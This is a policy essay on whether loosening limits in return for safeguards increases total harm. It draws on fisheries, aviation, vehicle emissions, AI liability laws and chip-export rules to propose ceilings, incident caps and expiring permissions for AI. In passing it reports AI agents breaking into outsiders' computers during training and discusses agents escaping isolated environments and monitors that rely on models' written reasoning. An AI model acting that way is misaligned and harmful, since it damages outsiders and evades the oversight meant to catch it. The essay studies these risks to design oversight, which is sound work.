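Observers in Hawaii measured the harm itself by counting turtles, but most checks measure a stand-in. A driving certificate recorded attendance, the scrubber test covered sulphur but not metals, and AI developers count refusals in tests. A stand-in works as long as it rises and falls with the harm, but a valuable permission gives people a reason to improve the stand-in without reducing the harm. Days at sea were a stand-in for cod deaths, and Kraak and colleagues found that between 2006 and 2010 the main Irish fleets fished steadily more in places where cod were fairly or very abundant. *Cod Plan*, from the British fishing-industry body NFFO, says that the extra days for avoiding cod were worthwhile, but accepts that verifying this is complex. Kraak and colleagues recommended giving each boat or fleet an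 allowance in tonnes of cod, which crews can measure and which relates more closely to cod deaths. Measuring the harm directly is not always safer, though. Mexico City's machines measured real exhaust, but sometimes from the wrong car. In 2016 the federal government told inspectors to read emissions from the onboard computers of cars made after 2006, about two thirds of those in the capital, because it considered the computers more reliable (*Mexico cracks down on capital's car pollution*). Those readings are a less direct measure of the exhaust, but they may be harder to fake.

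People have less reason to hold back when the harm falls on someone else. An airline loses its own aircraft in a collision, but a shipowner saves money on fuel and leaves the metals in the sea. The owners of the computers that AI agents broke into had no say in when training resumed. Harm to outsiders is also harder to count, because official records usually cover only the people subject to the rule. Scotland's records include the fish that camera boats landed, but not the fish that other boats threw away after leasing out their quota. When Hawaii's swordfish boats switched to tuna, they joined a fishery that uses far more hooks per set, according to Environment Hawaii, so counting only swordfish sets would overstate the fall in fishing. Shifting activity from one place to another can also reduce harm, as it may have done for turtles abroad when Hawaii's fishery reopened.

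The decision to loosen a limit relies on an estimate that may be wrong, and the damage from a mistake depends on how long it lasts. Air traffic controllers can suspend the smaller gap between aircraft as soon as severe turbulence makes it unsafe. Mexico City put every car back under the weekly ban about three weeks after its ozone emergency, whereas British Columbia's insurer took eight years to recommend ending the discount for learners. The EU cod plan had no way to stop its formula, which set each year's North Sea quota as if the previous cut in cod deaths had gone as planned. Scientists warned that it had not, but officials kept applying the formula. Kraak and colleagues think the effect on the quota was probably small, but the same defect could have done more damage in a plan where quotas actually limited the catch. Money already spent also slows withdrawal. A government that bans scrubber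 discharges now has to deal with the owners of more than 6,000 ships. An AI developer can stop a training run almost at once, but only after it notices the problem, which took OpenAI a week in July.

Seven cases are too few to show how much each of these five conditions matters, especially as the conditions tend to occur together. Hawaii, for example, had a loose limit on sets, a hard cap, a direct count and a quick closure procedure. The argument that it matters whether the limit was binding is mostly logical, while the arguments for the other four conditions depend more on these seven cases.

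### How the cases came to be chosen

The table cannot show how often a relaxation leads to rebound, because these cases are not a random sample. People write about a relaxation when something draws their attention, such as a lawsuit in Hawaii, a smog emergency in Mexico City, a cod stock that failed to recover or a break-in at Hugging Face. Disputes also attract attention, and World Bunkering (2025), a shipping trade magazine, promoted a feature on scrubbers by promising two scientific studies that "draw very different conclusions". If a regulator loosens a limit and little happens, there may be no lawsuit, no news report and no reason to pay for an evaluation.

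Successes often get only a few lines in accounts of failures. Kraak and colleagues briefly mention two that anyone searching for fisheries in trouble would pass over. The fishing rate for cod in the eastern Baltic fell to its target. In a British Columbia trawl fishery, where every boat carried an observer and discarded fish counted against the quota, crews learned to avoid species for which they had little quota left. Neither is clearly a case of a limit loosened in return for a safety measure, and the Baltic stock also benefited from strong generations of young fish and from Polish boats staying in port.

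The choice of cases is also biased in the other direction, because a case needs good records to be worth studying, and an authority that keeps good records may be better than most at preventing rebound. Where nobody counts the harm, a backfire could go unnoticed for years. The bias towards cases that went wrong is probably stronger, since nearly all of the seven became prominent through an accident, a lawsuit, a missed target or a public quarrel.

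Even a tally of the rows would mean little. Splitting the cod case into extra days and extra quota would make eight cases, and separating OpenAI from Anthropic would make nine. To estimate a frequency, researchers would have to list the cases before they knew the outcomes. For example, they could follow every American federal rule from one decade that loosened a limit because of a new safety device, including the rules nobody complained about. That would still leave out limits that companies set for themselves, which appear in no official register.

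## How AI permissions could be written to limit rebound

The seven cases do not show a typical rebound that a regulator could use to write a new rule, but a regulator can still calculate how much growth in use would cancel a given safeguard's benefit. If a safeguard cuts the harm from each use of an AI model by 90 per cent, use can grow tenfold before total harm returns to its old level.

AI sales have come close to growing tenfold in well under a year. Anthropic's annualised revenue reportedly rose about 7.2-fold between the end of 2025 and the end of July 2026. If use had grown as much, total harm would be about 72 per cent of its level before the safeguard, and growth would have offset 62 of the 90 percentage points that the safeguard removed. At the same pace, use would have reached ten times its old level about five weeks later.

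The example shows only how quickly a permission written for today's volume of use could end up covering several times that volume. The 62 points are not an estimate of rebound, because revenue is only a rough proxy for use and no safeguard caused the growth.

### Ceilings on use and caps on incidents

A regulator could raise the limit on use in steps, measuring the harm at each level before allowing more. NMFS began this way in Hawaii, where it held the swordfish fleet to about half its former fishing while it learned how the new hooks performed. Suppose a regulator wants to keep total harm at or below half its old level, and a safeguard cuts harm per use by 90 per cent in laboratory tests. If it worked as well in practice, use could grow fivefold. The regulator first lets use double and finds that the cut in practice is only 80 per cent. Total harm is then 40 per cent of its old level, and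 the regulator can raise the limit to at most 2.5 times the old use. If it had allowed the fivefold increase at once, total harm would have returned to its old level.

The European Union's code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with its AI law, lists a looser version of this idea among its example safeguards. According to the code's text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a developer might offer a model only to vetted users at first and widen access as it monitors the results. The code gives no numbers for these steps.

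A ceiling limits useful work along with harmful work. When demand exceeds the ceiling, the developer will probably sell access to whoever pays most, who may not be the customer with the most valuable use for it. The regulator also has to choose a unit to count. If it counts tasks, a developer can bundle ten small tasks into a large one. Counting tokens prevents that, but it penalises models for writing out their reasoning at length, and monitors rely on that written reasoning.

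A regulator can cap incidents without knowing how safe each use is. The regulator sets a maximum number of confirmed incidents, such as break-ins to outsiders' computers, and the permission stops automatically when a developer reaches it, just as Hawaii's fishery closed after catching its seventeenth loggerhead turtle. If the safeguard lets through twice as many incidents as promised, the developer reaches the cap in half the time, and total harm is about the same.

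The closure affects every customer, including a hospital that did nothing wrong and may have no substitute ready. Separate caps for each developer would at least stop a careless company from closing down the others, much as Hawaii's trip limits now put some of the consequences on the boat that catches the turtles. Incidents are also harder to count than turtles caught at sea, because a company may not notice a break-in by its own agents for days. If a company detects half of its incidents, a cap of ten allows about twenty. A company that improves its monitoring will also reach the cap sooner than a rival that doesn't monitor, which tempts companies to look less closely. Counting concealed incidents several times over would reduce that temptation. The regulator should also base the cap on how much harm is tolerable, because Hawaii's caps became much less effective when they were raised in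 line with the forecast catch.

### How much of the gain to give back

The EU's cod plan allowed the whole saving from selective nets to be returned as extra fishing days, while the English camera scheme returned only part of its saving as extra quota. An AI regulator could likewise decide in advance what share of a verified gain to return as extra use. If that share is *k* and the safeguard cuts harm per use by a fraction *s*, permitted growth in use is *k* times break-even growth, or *ks* / (1 − *s*). The table shows the results if the regulator returns half the gain.

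| Verified cut in harm per use | Permitted use, compared with before | Total harm if the estimate is right | Total harm if remaining harm per use is twice the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 1.5 times | 75 per cent of old level | 150 per cent |
| 80 per cent | 3 times | 60 per cent | 120 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 5.5 times | 55 per cent | 110 per cent |

Half is too generous for a regulator who thinks the remaining harm per use could be double the estimate. A safer method is to divide the level of use at which the whole gain disappears by the largest error the rule should allow for. For a 90 per cent cut in harm per use and a possible doubling of what remains, the limit is ten divided by two, or five times the old use. For a 50 per cent cut, the same calculation allows no growth. But if the estimate turns out to be right, people will have gone without some use that would have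 been safe enough.

Perhaps some safeguards should not count toward looser limits. Aviation authorities disregard collision-avoidance equipment when they decide how far apart aircraft must fly. The AI equivalent would be a last-resort system, such as one that shuts down an agent after it has escaped its isolated environment. A regulator could require the shutdown system but base its decision about what to permit on the isolation alone. One reason to do this is that the two could share a weakness, especially if a company uses one of its own models to monitor another. The drawback is that a developer has little commercial reason to improve a safeguard that never brings it more customers.

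### Checks during use and permissions that expire

A regulator could have an outside body examine a sample of what customers and agents do with a model, instead of relying on a test before release. This checking would probably have to be continuous, as with the cameras on Scotland's boats.

The sample would have to be very large. If auditors read 3,000 randomly chosen sessions and find no serious misuse, they can be 95 per cent confident only that the true rate is below about one in 1,000. At a million sessions a day, that could mean up to 1,000 cases of serious misuse daily. Auditors would therefore need automated filters to pick out suspicious sessions, and would have to test those filters too. Customers would lose some privacy, and the auditors' copies of the records would be worth stealing. The EU code makes less use of outsiders. It generally requires independent evaluators to test the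 most advanced models and gives some of them continued access after release, but they study the model rather than customers' records.

When the evidence is poor, an expiry date means that whoever wants to keep a permission has to act, rather than whoever wants to withdraw it. British Columbia's discount for learner drivers had no end date, so it stayed in force until someone withdrew it. A clean-car sticker in Mexico City lapsed unless the owner passed another test. For AI, the natural expiry date is the release of a new version, which may come sooner than any fixed date. OpenAI released the successor to GPT-6 Astra after only 75 days. Frequent renewals are expensive, however, and a business that builds its software on a model needs to know it will still have the model next year. Renewal can also become a formality, as it did for car owners in Mexico City who paid a bribe.

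### Where fisheries and air traffic are poor guides

Hawaii's cap worked because each turtle capture was a small harm and the fleet caused enough of them to count. A similar cap would not work for AI-assisted attacks that kill thousands of people, because even the first is unacceptable. A clean record is also weak evidence about such risks. If the chance of a catastrophe is 1 per cent a year, the chance of ten years without one is 90 per cent. If growth in use doubles the annual risk to 2 per cent, the chance of ten clean years is still 82 per cent, so nobody could tell from the record that the risk had doubled.

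Unauthorised actions and escapes from isolation are worth counting because they could help estimate the risk of AI accidents, as small height errors do in aviation. But the aviation estimates rely on long measurement of similar aircraft on known routes. There are no comparable data linking a model's minor violations to a catastrophe, so a target such as five accidents per billion hours would imply false precision.

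Harm per use is also much less stable than it was in the fishery, where boats kept the same hooks for 16 years. Suppose a regulator allows a developer to raise use fivefold because a safeguard has removed 90 per cent of the harm per use. The developer then replaces the model with a more capable one, and each misuse that gets past the same safeguard does three times as much damage. Total harm rises from 50 per cent of its original level to 150 per cent, although use has not increased further and nobody has broken a rule. A permission should therefore apply only to a named version of a model with named tools. The EU code partly does this by requiring developers to update their risk report before they release a change that materially undermines it. Such changes can include giving the model more computing power for each answer or access to new tools.

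Permission to publish an AI model's weights cannot be taken back. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy can run the model without its developer. Once the weights are published or stolen, no one can measure total use against a ceiling, shut off every copy when incidents reach a cap, or enforce an expiry date. The EU code lists withdrawal and recall among its remedies, but neither reaches copies on other people's computers, and the duty to protect the weights from theft ends once the developer has published them. A regulator deciding whether to allow publication should assume that some users will remove the safeguards and that use will grow without limit. The regulator has to get this decision right the first time, whereas the other permissions discussed here can start generously and be tightened later, though doing so has drawbacks.

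### The case for more generous permissions

Developers have less reason to adopt safeguards if they get nothing for them. Monitoring like the kind OpenAI added takes extra computing power, and a company that pays for it while its rivals don't will be at a disadvantage. Few Scottish whitefish boats in the North Sea took up the selective nets even when there was a reward for doing so. A government can avoid the problem by making a safeguard compulsory, as aviation authorities did with accurate altimeters. That works if officials know which safeguard to require. In AI, developers usually know more than officials, and rewarding results would encourage them to find protections that nobody has thought to require.

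Insurance might reward developers for safeguards without loosening their limits. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, distinguishes a company's activity level (how much of something it does) from its care level (how carefully it does it). A premium can affect both. Suppose each task a model performs causes an average of one cent of damage, and an insurer charges one cent per task. A safeguard that prevents 90 per cent of the damage cuts the premium to a tenth of a cent per task. The developer saves money by adding the safeguard but still pays for every extra task, so use grows only where it is worth more than the remaining harm.

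The scheme depends on the insurer knowing the damage per task and on the developer caring about the bill. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company but did the research without its funding, accepts that insurance also makes companies less careful, because someone else pays for accidents. Harm falls only if the insurer's monitoring, pricing and conditions outweigh that effect. A disaster could also cost more than a company's total assets, so the threat of a lawsuit does little to restrain the company. Trout proposes a narrow legal requirement to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a specialist insurer or one that the major developers own together. Pricing a catastrophe that has never happened would still involve a lot of guesswork.

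Tight limits can also send people to less careful suppliers. Suppose a careful company handles 100 tasks that each do one unit of harm. Capping it at 80 tasks prevents 20 units of harm. If a careless rival does five units of harm per task, four of the 20 blocked tasks moving there would cancel the benefit, and any more would increase total harm. The more harm the rival does per task, the fewer tasks have to move. Hawaii's fishery managers made the same argument about foreign boats.

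This is the stronger of the two objections, since a customer can change AI supplier far more easily than a country can replace a fleet. It is a reason to apply limits to every supplier in a market and to restrict only the dangerous functions. A firm that uses a model to summarise contracts has no reason to switch suppliers because the model refuses to write attack software. Neither remedy helps much against someone who wants the attack software and can download a model with its safeguards removed.

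### A model in which weak rules reduce safety

Rules can also lower safety even when the amount of use stays the same. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) model two companies that build a product together. The generalist makes an AI model, and the specialist then adapts it for a purpose such as medical screening. The companies agree beforehand how to divide the revenue. A regulator can set a minimum level of safety for either company's work, and they must comply or give up the product.

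In the simplest version, safety is the only quality that customers pay for. The generalist brings the product to safety level *β*₀ and the specialist raises it to *β*₁. Revenue is *r* for each unit of final safety, and the generalist keeps the share *δ*:

generalist's profit = *δrβ*₁ − *c*₀*β*₀²

specialist's profit = (1 − *δ*)*rβ*₁ − *c*₁(*β*₁ − *β*₀)²

The constants *c*₀ and *c*₁ set the cost of safety work. Because the cost grows with the square of the improvement, each further unit of safety costs more than the last.

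Let *r*, *c*₀ and *c*₁ all equal 1, and let the companies split the revenue equally. With no regulation, the generalist brings safety to 0.25, the specialist raises it to 0.5, and each earns 0.1875. Suppose a regulator then requires the specialist's finished product to reach 0.4, which is below the level it already achieves. The generalist can stop investing, because the specialist will have to bring the product up to 0.4 alone. The generalist's profit rises to 0.2, the specialist's falls to 0.04, and the product's safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4. With these values, a minimum below 0.375 changes nothing, one between 0.375 and 0.5 reduces safety, and one above 0.5 increases it, up to the point where the companies can no longer make a profit.

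Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule of this kind exists whenever costs take this form, both companies share the revenue, and the rule applies only to the specialist. They also prove that setting a suitable minimum for each company can make both better off. If the generalist must reach 0.5 and the finished product must reach 1, safety doubles and each company earns 0.25. Each company gains from the other's safety work, but without the minimums neither can rely on the other to do it.

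A second version adds performance, which customers also pay for, and allows work on one quality to raise or lower the cost of the other. Suppose each quality is equally costly on its own and customers pay twice as much for a unit of performance as for a unit of safety. If the two don't interfere, an unregulated generalist invests half as much in safety as in performance. If they interfere strongly enough (a cross-term half the size of each quality's own cost), it invests nothing in safety. In a simulation of this version with a generalist and three specialists, a safety minimum for the specialists alone made two of the three products less safe. Adding a minimum for the generalist avoided this.

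These results show what can happen under stated assumptions, but not how often it happens. The model assumes that customers pay for safety, which they may not do when the victims are outsiders, and that the regulator can measure safety perfectly. It also leaves out the amount of use, so "backfiring" here means a less safe product. In the terms used for the seven cases, harm per unit goes up, and any growth in activity would add to the harm. The lesson for someone writing a permission is to check the underlying AI model as well as the finished application, and to be wary of a standard that the industry already exceeds.

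### Laws that already reward checked safeguards

Some laws and proposals from 2025 and 2026 offer developers lighter duties or protection from lawsuits in return for safety checks. Chip-export rules have similarly offered larger or easier shipments. None of them makes the reward depend on a limit on total harm.

The EU published its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI are among the signatories, while PYMNTS reports that Meta refused to sign. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), signatories have less paperwork and more legal certainty than developers who prove compliance another way. PYMNTS also reports that regulators may look favourably on a signatory's commitments when they set fines. Developers get these benefits for signing and following the code, so they can get them without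 adding a new safeguard.

The code comes closest to relaxing its requirements in its rule for "similarly safe or safer" models. A developer compares a new model with one that has already had a full risk assessment or that was on the market before the code. If the new model scores no higher on tests of general and dangerous abilities, and the developer knows of no difference that would materially raise the risk, the developer can skip the independent evaluation and the six-monthly update of its risk report. If the older model later loses its status as a safe reference, the developer has six months to find another or carry out the checks it skipped.

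That is sensible for limiting harm per use, but total harm could still grow. A new model might match the old one on every test and cost a tenth as much, and people might then use it many times more. The code treats the number of users as a source of risk, and a material change in how people use a model can oblige the developer to revise its report. But the code sets no figure for how much growth is too much, and it leaves the developer to decide whether the risk is acceptable.

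California considered a much larger reward and then cut it back. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes the bill as it stood that March. The attorney general would approve private bodies to certify AI models and applications, and certification would be a full defence against claims for injury or property damage, except for intentional misconduct. A certifier's approval from the attorney general would expire after three years, and the attorney general could revoke it earlier if a product it had certified caused significant harm.

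According to the committee's analysis, immunity removes a reason to take care and leaves injured people to bear losses they did not cause. Immunity could also encourage companies to expand the risky activity. Under ordinary liability, a company that doubles its sales can expect to pay for about twice as many injuries. With a full defence, it pays no damages for extra injuries while its certificate lasts, whether they result from carelessness or growth. By May 2025, the bill instead offered only a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which an injured person could try to disprove, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025).

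The law that the governor signed in September 2026 is milder still. An audit that follows the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm, according to the final text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Audits are voluntary. The state will designate expert auditors, and the company they assess may pay them as long as the payment does not depend on the result. An auditor who hopes to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient, as a driving school did. A companion law, AB 1405, requires auditors to register and bars them from reviewing their own earlier work.

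Nine days later the governor ordered officials to speed up both laws. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) explains that the governor also used the order to request recommendations, due by 16 November, on placing auditors inside the leading AI companies and on a shutdown switch that the government could verify. Auditors inside a company could come close to the continuous checking that worked on Scotland's camera boats, if they see how AI is used in practice and can publish what they find.

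Chip-export rules apply the bargain more literally, because the number of advanced chips a country can buy limits how much AI its companies can train and run. Under a 2024 American rule, data centres that passed a review and agreed to inspections could receive chips without a separate licence each time, though still in limited quantities, according to Silicon's *US Moves To Facilitate AI Chip Shipments To Middle East*. In January 2025 the government went further with its AI Diffusion Rule, which capped total computing power for each of dozens of countries. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) calculated that a company with a special security certification could obtain more than six times the amount otherwise allowed for its whole country. One such company using its full allowance would have posed more risk than all of the country's uncertified buyers together, unless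 certification cut the risk per chip by at least 83 per cent.

Nobody can test that arithmetic against results, because the government announced that it would not enforce the rule and formally withdrew it in November 2026, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the withdrawal also ended the certification programme for data centres, although pre-approved organisations in the United Arab Emirates are exempt from a new licensing requirement there. Some proposals would still allow larger volumes in return for better security. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* argues that access to chips should depend on measures such as verifying their location. The sponsors of the Chip Security Act, as introduced in the U.S. Congress, hoped that such checks would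 allow "streamlined and larger shipments".

In January 2026, the United States loosened its rules on exporting advanced AI chips to China. Until then, officials had presumed they would refuse a licence for any such chip, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026). They now consider chips up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200 case by case, if the exporter meets conditions set out in the Federal Register (2026). Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* advises exporters to arrange independent testing in American laboratories and to keep records of who will use the chips remotely. The laboratory tests confirm how powerful a chip is, and therefore that it qualifies for review, but they don't show how it will be used.

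The rule that replaced the AI Diffusion Rule in November deals with displacement. A Chinese company that cannot buy enough chips can rent computing power from a data centre in another country. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere will provide a company headquartered in China or another restricted country with more computing power than about 570 of the most powerful chips covered by the January rule. The new rule counts the capacity of linked sites together, so a company cannot avoid the limit by spreading its work across connected buildings, although it could still rent smaller amounts from unconnected suppliers.
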